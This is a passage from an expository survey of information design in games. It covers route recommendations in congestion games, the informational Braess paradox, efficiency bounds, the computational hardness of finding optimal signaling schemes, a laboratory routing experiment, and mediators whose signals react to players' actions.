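Koessler and colleagues proved in 2023 that the same is true of every game with very many small players, a single payoff state and a strictly concave potential. Let *y*\* be the flow at the peak of the potential, Φ, and let *y* be a flow drawn by an obedient scheme. A concave function lies below its tangents, so

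Φ(*y*\*) − Φ(*y*) ≤ Σ (*y*ᵣ\* − *y*ᵣ) *u*ᵣ(*y*),

where the sum runs over the actions *r*. Now average both sides over the flows that the scheme might draw. The terms with *y*ᵣ add up to the expected payoff of an obedient player. The terms with *y*ᵣ\* add up to a weighted average of what a player would get by ignoring the recommendations and always taking the same action. Obeying is at least as good as that, so the right side is zero or negative on average.

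The average potential under the scheme is therefore at least Φ(*y*\*). No flow has a higher potential than *y*\*, so every flow that the scheme draws must maximize Φ. Since Φ is strictly concave, its only maximizer is *y*\*, the Wardrop equilibrium.

The proof compares obeying only with always taking the same action, so the result holds even if players must decide in advance whether to follow the whole plan. That rule did help the countries in the pollution-cutting game, where the potential's slope was a country's gain from cutting slightly more. With small players, the slope is instead the whole payoff from an action, which is why the tangent inequality can be compared with the obedience condition.

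When the state is uncertain, players need only be willing to obey on average over the states. In the accident example, the flow of ¾ is not an equilibrium if drivers know that A is clear, since A costs 0.75. The flow of ¼ is not an equilibrium if they know about an accident, since A costs 1.25. The designer can use both flows because a driver who hears "B" cannot tell which one is in use.

The result also depends on concavity. Suppose people can stay out of an online platform and get 1, or join and get the smaller of 4*y* and 4 − 4*y*, where *y* is the share who join. The platform becomes more useful until half the population has joined, then gets crowded. Mitsche, Saad and Saia originally used a bar as the example. In equilibrium, the share who join is 0, ¼ or ¾, and everyone gets 1 in each case. Public signals can only switch between these equilibria.

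Koessler and colleagues split the population into two halves. The designer tells only the first half to join, only the second half to join, or neither, each with probability ⅓. People who hear "join" know that the other half is staying out, so they get 2 by joining. People who hear "stay out" think it equally likely that half the population is joining or nobody is. Joining would give them 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, an average of 1, so they are willing to stay out.

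Two times in three, half the population joins and the average payoff is 1.5. Otherwise everyone gets 1, so the overall average is 4/3. The scheme is very similar to Aumann's three cards, with half the population in the place of each driver. The scheme works because the potential is not concave. The potential falls until a quarter of the population has joined, rises until three quarters have, and then falls again.

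### Why drivers cannot settle on a worse equilibrium

The platform scheme works only if people play the equilibrium the designer wants. If everyone ignored the messages and stayed out, nobody would gain by joining alone, so this is also an equilibrium, in which everyone gets 1.

The recommendations in the accident example don't have this problem. Suppose that 10% of the drivers who heard "B" took A anyway. The share on A would rise to 0.775 when it was clear and 0.325 after an accident. For drivers who heard "B", A would then cost ½ × 0.775 + ½ × 1.325 = 1.05 on average, so they would do better to return to B. It is also not an equilibrium for everyone to do the opposite of what they heard, as it is in the version of Chicken with a milder crash. A would then cost 0.25 when clear and 1.75 after an accident, so drivers who heard "A" would expect it to cost only 0.4 and would take it.

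Koessler and colleagues prove that if the potential is strictly concave in every state, every information structure leads to exactly one pattern of flows in equilibrium.

The proof treats the people in each group who have seen a particular signal as a separate population. It then averages the potentials over all states and combinations of signals, weighted by their probabilities. This average is a potential for the whole game with signals, because its slope for each population and action is the action's expected payoff multiplied by the probability of that population's signal. The equilibrium flows are the ones that maximise this potential. They are unique because the potential is a weighted sum of strictly concave functions of the flow.

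If the scheme satisfies the obedience conditions, obeying is an equilibrium, so it must produce that one pattern. The designer can therefore be sure of achieving any Bayes correlated Wardrop equilibrium that uses finitely many flows with rational shares, and she needs only simple recommendations to a finite number of equal groups. If a share is irrational, as when the accident probability is ½ and the formula contains √½, she can get as close as she likes by using more groups.

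In games where players encourage one another, by contrast, the designer may be able to guarantee far less than the best equilibrium offers. For example, she could guarantee joint investment by the two firms only 22% of the time. Congestion removes this problem because a road becomes less attractive as it gets more crowded.

On most road networks, the potential is concave but not strictly concave. For instance, if drivers choose between two bridges and then between two tunnels, different combinations of routes can put the same traffic on each bridge and tunnel. Koessler and colleagues show that such networks may have several equilibria, but all of them have the same average travel cost. *Bayesian Equilibria of Heterogeneous Non-Atomic Routing Games with Private Information* (2026) proves that equilibrium also exists and is unique when ordinary drivers share the roads with a fleet that a single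 operator coordinates.

Drivers still have to agree with the designer about the odds of an accident. In the accident example, drivers who hear "B" are exactly indifferent if they think that accidents happen 25% of the time. A driver who thinks the figure is 20% would expect A to cost 0.964 after hearing "B", and would take A. *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (Hu and Ferguson, 2026) studies recommendations that drivers will follow for any prior within some distance of the designer's. The lowest achievable cost rises as this range widens.

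For example, suppose the true probability of an accident on A is still 25%, but the designer wants every driver who believes it is between 20% and 30% to follow her recommendation. She can send about 78% of drivers to A when it is clear and 25% after an accident, which raises the average cost from 0.875 to about 0.888.

### When knowing more roads makes drivers slower

Information can also make every driver worse off. In the paradox Braess described in 1968, a new road slows everyone down, and *On Information Controls* (2026) points out that telling drivers about an existing road can have the same effect.

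Suppose drivers can go from start to finish through either of two junctions, X or Y. The travel time on the road from the start to X, and on the road from Y to the finish, equals the share of drivers using that road. The travel time on each of the other two roads, from X to the finish and from the start to Y, is always 1. In equilibrium, half the drivers take each route, and everyone's total travel time is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

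There is also a link from X to Y that takes no time to travel, but nobody knows about it. A driver who discovered it could go through X and then Y in 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1. If everyone hears of it, they all take that route, and each trip takes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Going back to either old route would also take 2, so nobody gains by doing so.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, study drivers who know different sets of roads, perhaps because only some of them use a navigation app. Each driver picks the cheapest route they know. If a share *s* of drivers learn about the link, they pay 1 + *s* and the others pay 1.5 + *s*/2:

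| Share who know about the link | Cost for those who know | Cost for the others | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.625 | 1.53 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.63 |
| 75% | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.78 |
| 100% | 2 | | 2 |

A driver who knows about the link always has a faster trip than one who doesn't, so everyone would want the app. But once more than half the drivers have it, their trips take longer than they did when nobody had it.

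The designer's remedy is to say nothing about the link, which can work even if drivers know that it exists. Suppose the link takes no time to cross on half of all days and 2 units of time on the rest, when it floods. Without further information, drivers expect it to take 1, so the route that uses it would take 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2. They avoid it, and their trips take 1.5. If the designer announced the state of the link every day, trips would take 2 on dry days and 1.5 on wet ones, an average of 1.75. Saying nothing is the best obedient rule here, since even a planner who could choose every driver's route would not use the link.

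Acemoglu and colleagues show which road networks can never produce the paradox. In a network they call linearly independent, each route includes at least one road that no other route uses. Two parallel roads are an example. If cars can use the free link in both directions, the network containing it is not linearly independent, because the route that crosses the link from Y to X shares all its roads with other routes. Drivers who learn about more roads never end up worse off if the network consists of linearly independent parts joined end to end. For any other network, some set of road costs produces the paradox.

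Few real networks are of the kind where extra information cannot hurt the drivers who receive it, so Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that route guidance may well make traffic worse. Even in those networks, the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover other drivers. With just two parallel roads, drivers who already used one can lose when others find out about it.

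## Efficiency bounds, computation and laboratory evidence

In the accident example, the best recommendations bring the drivers' average cost down to 0.875, while the lowest possible average cost is 0.8125. Computer scientists describe such gaps with two ratios. The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, and the price of stability uses the cost of the best equilibrium instead.

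A driver in this example can always take route B at a cost of 1, so no obedient scheme can raise the average cost above 1. With no information, the average is exactly 1. Across all Bayes correlated equilibria, the price of anarchy is therefore 1/0.8125, or about 1.23, and the price of stability is 0.875/0.8125, or about 1.08.

The price of stability is 1 whenever recommendations can reach the lowest possible cost. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) extends Cianfanelli's conditions for this beyond parallel roads, to networks where travel times rise linearly with traffic and the number of drivers on each route can be worked out from the traffic on each road.

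### How much better than telling everyone the state

Nachbar and Xu (2020), in *The Power of Signaling*, prove a limit on how much any signaling scheme can improve on telling every player the state. Let *r* be the largest price of anarchy in any state when the players know the state. Full information then costs at most *r* times the lowest possible cost in each state. No scheme can cost less than that minimum, so full information costs at most *r* times as much as the best scheme.

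In the accident example, the drivers' average cost is 1 when they know that A is clear, and the lowest possible cost is ¾, a ratio of 4/3. After an accident, both costs are 1. So *r* is 4/3, and no scheme could bring the average cost below ¾. The ratio *r* is at most 4/3 in any network with very many drivers and travel times that rise linearly with traffic.

Private signals sometimes reach Nachbar and Xu's limit. Zhou, Nguyen and Xu (2021), in *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games*, give an example with two drivers and three roads. One of the first two roads is fast and the other is slow, and each is equally likely to be the fast one. The fast road costs a driver 0 if alone and 1 if both drivers take it. The slow road costs 2, and the third road always costs just under 1.2.

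| Information | What the drivers do | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Each takes one of the first two roads | 2 |
| Both know the fast road | Both take it | 2 |
| Best public signal, right 80% of the time | One follows it, the other takes the third road | 1.6 |
| Only one driver knows the fast road | That driver takes it, the other takes the third road | 1.2 |

The uninformed driver in the last row expects either of the first two roads to cost 1.5, because the other driver will be on the fast one. The third road costs less, so the drivers take different roads without a toll. Their total cost is the lowest possible. Under full information the total cost is 5/3 as high, which equals the price of anarchy in each state.

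There is no such limit on how much signals can improve on no information. If one of two roads is blocked and a driver doesn't know which, telling the driver saves half of the blocked road's delay on average, however long that delay is.

### When players have information the designer may lack

In *The power of mediators* (2025), Fujii finds similar guarantees for games where the players have private information. These results measure total welfare instead of cost, so both ratios are at most 1 and higher is better. The games must meet the following conditions:

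- Total welfare never falls when someone adds an action, and an action adds less when others have already chosen more actions.
- The players' payoffs add up to no more than total welfare.
- Each player's payoff is at least as large as the amount their action adds to total welfare.

The last condition means that a player's presence never benefits the other players as a group. Many situations with crowding satisfy it, such as shops competing for customers.

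If the players have no private information, the price of anarchy is at least ½. Let *W* be the expected welfare under an obedient scheme and *W*\* the highest possible welfare. A player who ignored the recommendations and took their part in the ideal outcome would earn at least what that action added to welfare, but no more than they earn by obeying. The players' payoffs under the scheme therefore total at least what the ideal actions would add to the welfare from the actions already chosen, which is at least *W*\* − *W*. Their payoffs total at most *W*, so *W* ≥ *W*\* − *W*, and *W* is at least half of *W*\*.

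With private information, a player may not know their part in the ideal outcome because that part depends on what the others know. Fujii therefore gets different guarantees for different kinds of mediator. The table gives them as shares of the highest possible welfare, for *n* players whose information is either independent or correlated. The figures for the best equilibrium apply only to games in which each player's payoff equals what their action adds to welfare.

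| | Worst equilibrium, independent | Worst equilibrium, correlated | Best equilibrium, independent | Best equilibrium, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes Nash equilibrium | 1/2 | of order 1/√*n* | 0.632 | of order 1/√*n* |
| Communication equilibrium (the mediator asks the players) | 1/2 | of order 1/√*n* | at most 0.8 | at most 0.8 |
| Bayesian solution (the mediator knows what the players know) | between 0.316 and 0.441 | of order 1/√*n* | 1 | 1 |

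The first row also applies to strategic-form and agent-normal-form correlated equilibria. Payoffs in these games depend only on the players' actions and combined information, so the Bayesian solution is the same as a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

Fujii's example for the 0.8 figure has two players, which we can picture as food vans. The first van is parked either at a beach worth 2 or in an alley worth almost nothing, with equal probability. The second can either serve both the beach and the alley or go to a station worth 1. Each van earns the value of the places that only it serves. A mediator who knows where the first van is can send the second to serve the beach and the alley if the first is in the alley, and to the station otherwise. The vans then serve places worth 2 or 3 in total, an average of 2.5.

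If the mediator has to ask the first van's driver, the driver will always give whichever answer sends the other van to the station. The answer is therefore useless, and the second van always serves the beach and the alley. The total is then 2, which is four fifths of the best total.

A mediator who knows more can also do more harm. Suppose there are *n* places worth 1 each, *n*/2 small traders and *n*/2 large traders. Each small trader can work in only one place, drawn at random. Large traders can go anywhere and take all the business from any small traders there. In the best outcome, the large traders spread out over empty places, and about 89% of places have a trader when *n* is large.

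The mediator can instead pair each large trader with a small one and send the large trader to the small trader's place. The traders then serve only 39% of places, or 44% of the best total. The large traders obey because the other large traders are equally likely to be anywhere else. If the mediator had to ask small traders for their places, a small trader could keep their business by naming the wrong one.

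### Finding the best scheme

The linear program for the best scheme has one unknown probability for each action profile in each state. With *N* drivers, *R* routes and two states, that is 2 × *R*ᴺ unknowns. For twenty drivers and three routes, the program has only 120 obedience inequalities but almost 7 billion unknowns.

If the drivers are identical, the designer only needs to know how many take each route. She can shuffle the drivers at random before sending any recommendations. The shuffled scheme is an average of obedient schemes, so it is also obedient, and its total cost is the same. Let *n* be the list of numbers of drivers on each route, *μ*(*n* | *θ*) its probability in state *θ*, and *c*ᵣ the cost of route *r*. Drivers who hear "*r*" have no reason to switch to route *s* if

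Σ *n*ᵣ [*c*ₛ(*n*ₛ + 1, *θ*) − *c*ᵣ(*n*ᵣ, *θ*)] *μ*(*n* | *θ*) *ψ*(*θ*) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over *n* and *θ*, and *ψ* is the common prior. The 1 is there because a driver who switches to *s* adds to the traffic on it. This makes the program much smaller:

| Drivers | Routes | Unknowns, tracking each driver | Unknowns, tracking only the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 118,098 | 132 |
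| 20 | 3 | about 7 billion | 462 |
| 100 | 3 | about 10⁴⁸ | 10,302 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 × 10²⁰ | about 20 million |

Koessler and colleagues note that with very many small drivers, the size of the program depends only on the numbers of actions and states, not on the number of drivers. The accident example has just two unknowns, the share of drivers on A when it is clear and the share after an accident. But the program is no longer linear, because those shares also determine the costs.

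Zhou and colleagues extend the method to drivers who have different routes available. Their program also includes the probability that each driver takes each route, given the number of drivers on every route. With 20 drivers, three routes and two states, it has 27,720 unknowns. They show how to turn the probabilities in its solution into a random choice among complete assignments, all of which put the right number of drivers on each route. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of drivers, for a fixed number of routes.

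But a road network can have a huge number of routes. In a city grid of 10 blocks by 10, there are 184,756 ways to drive from one corner to the opposite one without turning back, so even listing how many drivers take each route is impractical.

### Obeying before or after the recommendation

The programs above require drivers to be willing to obey each recommendation after hearing it. Under the weaker condition used earlier for auctions and pollution cuts, each player decides in advance whether to follow the whole plan or always take the same action. The two conditions are the same for a player with two actions and no private information because, as in the accident example, always taking A differs from obeying only when the recommendation is "B".

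With three routes, the conditions can differ. Suppose a driver has a choice of routes whose travel times, in minutes, depend on two equally likely road conditions:

| Route | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 20 |

The council wants to keep cars off B because that road goes past a school. It recommends A in condition 1 and C in condition 2, so the average trip takes 15 minutes. Always taking A, or always taking B, would take 25 minutes on average, and always taking C would take 20. A driver who decides in advance will therefore accept the plan. But a driver who can reconsider after hearing "C" will realise that B takes only 10 minutes, and will take B.

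To prevent this, the council can also recommend C half the time in condition 1. A driver who hears "C" then thinks condition 1 has probability 1/3, so B would take 20 minutes on average, the same as C. The average trip now takes 17.5 minutes, 2.5 minutes longer than if drivers could not reconsider.

Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling in Bayesian Network Congestion Games*, use the weaker condition. They argue that it suits a navigation app because a driver either adopts the app or relies on prior beliefs, and that drivers may keep such a commitment to protect their reputation or because of a contract or penalties. Fujii, however, thinks the condition gives a mediator a "somewhat unnatural power" to make players follow recommendations they have already heard. A navigation app, for example, can't stop a driver from seeing its suggestion and taking another road.

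The weaker condition makes the best scheme easier to find in some networks. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that an efficient method exists if all drivers share the same start and destination and each road's cost is affine, meaning a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to traffic. The linear program has too many unknowns to write down but relatively few inequalities. Every linear program has a dual, in which the unknowns and the inequalities trade places, so the dual here has few unknowns and a huge number of inequalities.

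The ellipsoid method can solve the dual without listing its inequalities, provided that some routine can find a violated inequality whenever one exists. Castiglioni and colleagues build this routine by treating each road as a set of lanes. Each lane takes one car and has a cost at least as high as the one before, and the routine finds the way to send all the cars through the network with the lowest total cost.

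If drivers have different starts or destinations, the problem becomes NP-hard, so a method that always solved it quickly would also give fast methods for a very large class of problems for which none is known. Castiglioni and colleagues prove this using the logic puzzle 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions. They convert any such puzzle into a congestion game that has a scheme with sufficiently low cost exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The result holds even if costs are affine, everyone knows the state and each player picks just one resource. In these games, a planner who could assign players to resources could quickly find the lowest-cost assignment, so the difficulty comes from having to persuade the players.

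These results do not settle how hard the problem is when players can reconsider after each recommendation. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that it is NP-hard with many resources, even if the players are identical and know the state. As evidence, they prove that finding a violated inequality in the dual is NP-hard in this case, even when costs are affine.

A road authority that can't compute the best scheme could tell everyone the state instead. With very many drivers and affine costs, the average cost is then at most a third higher than under the best scheme, by Nachbar and Xu's limit.

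### Do people follow recommendations?

The theory assumes that players work out what each recommendation reveals and trust the others to obey. Zhu and Savla (2022) report in *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* that almost all earlier experiments on correlated equilibrium used games with two players and two actions each. Most of these games were Chicken or the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to go out together but prefer different places.

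People in those experiments were more likely to obey if they understood how their choices affected their payoffs and how the experimenters generated the recommendations. They were also more likely to obey if doing so gave both players at least as much as a Nash equilibrium, and if each trusted the other to obey. So people seem to want a plan to be good for them as well as to satisfy the obedience constraints.

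Zhu and Savla tested route recommendations on undergraduates at the University of Southern California in 2022. They recruited 34 students and used the data from 33, each of whom chose among three routes 100 times. In every round, the computer drew one of five road conditions and recommended a route. It used the scheme with the lowest average cost among those that satisfied obedience after each recommendation.

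Participants took part one at a time. Each saw the recommendation, forecasts of the travel time on every route in every condition, and a rating out of 5 based on earlier reviews of the recommendations. After choosing a route, they saw the actual travel times and reviewed the recommendation.

Participants followed about 87% of the recommendations. The rating started at 2.5 in each session and reached about 4.67 by the end of the last one. Participants were much more likely to obey when the rating was high.

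There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The experimenters told participants to follow recommendations in proportion to the rating, so the rating's effect may partly reflect the instructions. Participants earned $10 for turning up and up to $10 more for making choices similar to those of earlier participants, so they had no financial reason to find the fastest route. The review slider started at 5, and 24 of the 33 participants gave a 5 in at least half of their rounds.

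The experiment also tested an explanation of how drivers might learn to obey without calculating probabilities. In Zhu and Savla's earlier model, drivers consider how much longer the recommended routes have taken than the alternatives, averaged over all drivers and past rounds. The larger this average, called regret, the more drivers ignore the recommendations. If the scheme is obedient, regret falls toward zero and everyone eventually follows the recommendations.

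The experiment supported this only partly. The fit between regret and the rating was poor over all 3,300 rounds. After Zhu and Savla dropped roughly half the data, including the rounds with low regret, differences in regret accounted for about 62% of the variation in the rating. They suggest repeating the experiment with an obedient scheme that leaves drivers worse off than they would be without recommendations, to test whether people still follow advice that is bad for them as a group.

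The experiment could not show whether recommendations reduce congestion, because only one person took part at a time and the computer simulated the other drivers. The simulated drivers obeyed in proportion to the rating and otherwise chose as earlier participants had. Zhu and Savla calculate that, if everyone obeyed, the scheme would lower the average cost by about 13% compared with the equilibrium without recommendations.

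An obedience rate of 87% could reduce or increase congestion, depending on which recommendations people ignore. Suppose that in the accident example, 13% of drivers do the opposite of what they are told. The share on A is then 68.5% when it is clear and 31.5% after an accident, and the average cost falls from 0.875 to about 0.863. The mistakes help because too many drivers use A on clear days even under the best recommendations. But if 13% of the drivers told to take B take A instead and everyone else obeys, the average cost rises to about 0.903.

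## Why signals do not respond to the players' actions

In every scheme so far, the messages go out before anyone acts. Drivers who hear "B" and take A anyway make A slower, but they don't change what the other drivers hear. Economists call such signals exogenous. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (Rapsch, 2025) uses "exogenous uncertainty" for the parts of an outcome that don't come from anyone's decisions. When applied to signals, "exogenous" can mean several things, and Bayes correlated equilibrium assumes only some of them.

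| Possible meaning | Does Bayes correlated equilibrium assume it? |
|---|---|
| Signals carry information about the payoff state but not about what other players will do | No |
| The probabilities of the signals stay the same whatever the players do | Yes |
| Players get their signals for free and do not choose them | Yes |

Recommendations often carry information about what other players will do, as "dare" does in Chicken. Under the government's best rule for two firms that crowd each other, both invest only in good markets, so a firm that hears "invest" learns that the other will invest with probability 0.69. The recommendations depend only on the market and on chance, but they predict behaviour because they are correlated and each firm follows its own recommendation.

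A player who departs from the plan, however, changes neither the other players' signals nor its own beliefs. Suppose firm 1 hears "invest" but stays out. Firm 2 already has its recommendation, so it still invests with probability 0.69. Firm 1's beliefs about the market are also the same as if it had invested, because they depend only on the signal it received. The obedience inequality therefore uses the same probabilities for the recommended action and every alternative.

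### Why the signals come first

The basic game has a single round in which all players act at once. A signal could respond to player 1's action only if player 2 received it after player 1 acted and before choosing an action. That would give the game an order of moves, making it a different game. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* therefore defines an extra signal in a one-round game as a rule that assigns probabilities to new signals based on the payoff state and the players' existing signals, but not their actions.

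The proof that Bayes correlated equilibrium covers every information structure depends on signals not responding to actions. It starts from an equilibrium with arbitrary signals and compares *a*ᵢ with *a*ᵢ′, using the same signal probabilities *φ*(*m* | *t*, *θ*) for both. If the signals reacted to player *i*'s action, the probabilities after *a*ᵢ′ would differ from those after *a*ᵢ. The decision rule *σ* describes only what happens when everyone follows the plan, so it wouldn't contain the probabilities after *a*ᵢ′, and the obedience inequality would no longer follow.

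### A player's own action as part of the world

In his 1987 paper, Aumann adopted the Bayesian view that probabilities should be available for everything, including a player's own choice of strategy as well as other players' choices. Each state of the world in his model is a complete description that includes what every player does. This seems to leave no room for choice. If the state already specifies that a driver yields, it's unclear what it means for the driver to consider daring.

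The proof of his theorem supplies an answer. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge*, *s*ᵢ(*ω*) is player *i*'s action in the world *ω*, and *s*₋ᵢ(*ω*) lists the others' actions. Players know their own actions. A deviation is a rule *g*ᵢ that replaces each of the player's actions with some action, such as "dare whenever I would have yielded". A rational player satisfies

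E[*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[*u*ᵢ(*g*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ), *s*₋ᵢ)].

The others' actions are the same on both sides of the obedience constraint. In each possible world, the player changes only their own action.

With Aumann's three cards, a driver told to yield doesn't know whether the other driver was told to dare or to yield. Daring instead would cause a crash, with a payoff of 0, in the first case and give the driver a payoff of 7 in the second. No card tells both drivers to dare, so a crash has probability zero under the mediator's plan. The driver must still consider it, because the other driver, if told to dare, would still dare.

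The LessWrong post *An extension of Aumann's approach for reducing game theory* points out that this kind of rationality is causal decision theory, in which a person judges an action by what it would cause and ignores what it would reveal.

### Why no signal brings cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

An action is strictly dominated if some other action earns the player more whatever the others do and whatever the payoff state is. Suppose that *a*ᵢ′ dominates *a*ᵢ in this way. In the obedience inequality for *a*ᵢ, every term has the form

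[*u*ᵢ((*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ), *θ*) − *u*ᵢ((*a*ᵢ′, *a*₋ᵢ), *θ*)] × (the probability of that case).

Every bracket is negative and every probability is at least zero, so the sum can reach zero only if all the probabilities are zero. An obedient rule therefore never recommends *a*ᵢ. Since obedient rules cover every information structure, no signal can lead a player to take *a*ᵢ.

The result also holds if *a*ᵢ is worse than a random mixture of other actions. If we multiply the inequality for each action in the mixture by that action's probability and add them up, every bracket in the sum is again negative. We can also remove all the dominated actions, then any that are dominated in the smaller game that remains, and so on.

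Signals cannot get a player to take an action if another action is better for the player in every state, or at least better on average under any belief the player could have. But a government can get a firm to invest in a bad market, even though doing so always loses money, because the firm doesn't know that the market is bad.

Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. If a player believes after seeing a signal that the other will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1. Defecting earns 1 more for every *p*, so both players defect after every possible signal.

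Each defection costs the other player 3, which is the externality. A tax of more than 1 on defecting would stop it.

### Letting the signals react

Suppose instead that the players move one after the other. A fair coin decides the order, and neither player learns it. A mediator sees what each player does. She tells the first player to cooperate, and tells the second to cooperate if the first cooperated and to defect if the first defected.

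A player who is told to cooperate and obeys gets 3. A player who defects instead is equally likely to be moving first or second. If they move first, the mediator tells the other player to defect and both get 1. If they move second, the other player has already cooperated and the defector gets 4. Defecting therefore earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 2.5 on average, less than the 3 from obeying, so both players cooperate.

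The threat is credible because a player who hears "defect" knows that the other has already defected, and so gets 1 by defecting but 0 by cooperating. The players must not know the order in which they move, because a player who knew that the other had already cooperated would defect and get 4. Expecting this, a player who knew they were first would defect as well. The mediator therefore has to reveal defections and hide cooperation.

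The idea of using an unknown order of moves in this way comes from Nishihara (1997), *A resolution of N-person prisoners' dilemma*. A later article by Nishihara, in Japanese, shows that when the players are in symmetric positions, letting them see earlier defections supports cooperation at least as well as any other information structure.

Salcedo (2013), in *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments*, gives the example of two suspects who hire the same lawyer. The lawyer schedules and attends all their meetings with the prosecutor, and always advises each suspect to stay silent unless the other has already confessed, in which case the advice is to confess. The lawyer tells the suspects nothing else.

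If the mediator notices a defection only with probability *δ*, defecting earns 4 − 1.5*δ*, so both players still cooperate as long as *δ* is at least 2/3. With these payoffs, they also cooperate when the coin is biased, as long as each has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of moving first.

The scheme also works in larger groups. Suppose that each of *n* players gains 1 by defecting and that each defection lowers the others' payoffs by 3 in total, split equally. A player who defects expects half of the others to move later and defect in response, which lowers the player's own payoff by 1.5.

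In all these cases, a player is better off not defecting if the gain from defecting is less than half the harm it does to others. A Pigouvian tax, equal to the whole harm, would deter any defection whose gain was less than the harm.

These signals can also prevent investment when no advance signals could. In that example, each firm's investment earns it 0.55 in a good market or 0.1 in a bad one, and costs the other firm 0.8. Suppose the firms move one after the other without knowing who is first, learn nothing about the market, and hear "stay out" unless the other has already invested. Investing earns a firm 0.325 on average, but half the time it leads the other firm to invest too, which costs the first firm an average of 0.4. Both firms therefore stay out and get 0.

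If the firms knew the market was good, they would invest anyway, because investing would earn 0.55, more than 0.4. So the mediator must hide both the state of the market and the order of moves.

### What reactions can and cannot enforce

The scheme fails in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, where both players got 2 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected, and a lone defector got 6. A player with probability *p* of moving first would expect *p* + 6(1 − *p*) from defecting, which is at most 2 only if *p* is at least 0.8. The players can't both have an 80% chance of moving first. With a fair coin, Salcedo's condition is that the gain from defecting against a cooperator must not exceed the loss when both defect instead of cooperating, but here the gain is 4 and the loss is 1.

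Salcedo's general condition shows what the reactions add. Suppose there are two players and no payoff uncertainty. The mediator aims for the action profile *a* with probability *α*(*a*), and player *i* then moves first with probability *f*ᵢ(*a*). Let *w*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ′) be the least that player *i* can get from the action *a*ᵢ′, which is what the player gets if the other responds with the worst punishment. Player *i* takes the recommended action *a*ᵢ if

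Σ *α*(*a*) [*u*ᵢ(*a*) − (1 − *f*ᵢ(*a*)) *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ′, *a*₋ᵢ) − *f*ᵢ(*a*) *w*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ′)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the other player's actions. If *f*ᵢ were always zero, so that no one could punish a deviation, this would be Aumann's condition for a correlated equilibrium. With *f*ᵢ above zero, the recommended action and its alternative face different behaviour from the other player, and the argument about dominated actions no longer applies. An action is certainly out of reach if the best it can earn is less than the worst some other action can earn. This never rules out cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, because two cooperators each earn more than two defectors. Cooperating can still be out of reach, as in the first section's game, where the mediator can't make both players likely enough to move first.

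Salcedo also retells Chicken as a story about two business partners who each work or shirk. With the payoffs used earlier, the best cards give each partner 5.25. A mediator who reacts to the partners' choices can have both work nearly all the time, which gives each almost 6. A partner who shirks when told to work gets 7 if they move second. If they move first, the mediator tells the other to shirk too and both get 0, so disobeying gives 3.5 on average.

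A partner who knew that the other had shirked would rather work and get 2 than carry out this punishment, a problem that doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma. The mediator can avoid it by occasionally telling just one partner to shirk when nobody has deviated. A partner who hears "shirk" then assumes that this is one of those occasions and that the other is working. Salcedo notes that any action the plan sometimes uses anyway can serve as a punishment, because the person carrying it out doesn't know it is one.

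In *Sequential Information Design* (Doval and Ely, 2020), the payoffs may be uncertain, and the analyst may not know what the players know or the order in which they move. The article describes every outcome that could arise in equilibrium under some information and some order. It considers only games in which players can't hand over their choice to someone else, know which action they are taking when they take it, and can't rule out some of their actions before making their final choice.

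In their supplement, Doval and Ely show that dropping any of these conditions allows new outcomes. In one example, both players get 5 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and leaves the other with −10. A mediator who reacts to the players' actions can secure cooperation only if each player has exactly a 50% chance of moving first. If one player could instead let the other choose a single action for both of them, the other would choose cooperation because 5 is more than 0. Delegation would also work in the first section's prisoner's dilemma, where signals that react to the players' actions fail. It requires a way to bind the players, much as Coase's bargaining requires enforceable agreements.

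### Games with several stages

In *Sequential Information Design*, the order of moves can vary. Makris and Renou (2023), in *Information design in multistage games*, take the order as known and study what extra signals could do. In an earlier version of the paper, they write that this assumption suits the weekly auctions in which central banks lend to other banks, because the rules are public, but suits the Brexit negotiations less well, because it was hard to tell what game the parties were playing.

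One of their examples has the following payoffs, which we can think of as a firm's and a customer's. The firm makes a good or a shoddy product, and the customer, who can't see its quality, then decides whether to buy it.

- If the customer buys a good product, each gets 2.
- If the customer buys a shoddy product, the firm gets 3 and the customer gets 0.
- If the customer doesn't buy, the customer gets 1. The firm gets 1 if its product was shoddy and less if it was good.

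The firm earns more from a shoddy product whether the customer buys or not, so no signal sent before the firm acts can lead it to make a good one. The customer expects this and doesn't buy, and each gets a payoff of 1. If the customer can learn the quality before deciding whether to buy, the firm makes a good product and each gets 2.

A designer who cares only about the firm can do better. Half the time she tells the firm to make a good product, and half the time a shoddy one. She recommends that the customer buy only if the firm has done as she said. A firm told to make a good product obeys, because otherwise the customer would not buy. A customer who hears "buy" has an even chance of getting a good product and expects a payoff of 1, the same as from not buying. The firm gets 2.5 on average. No information could give the firm more, since the customer can always get 1 by not buying.

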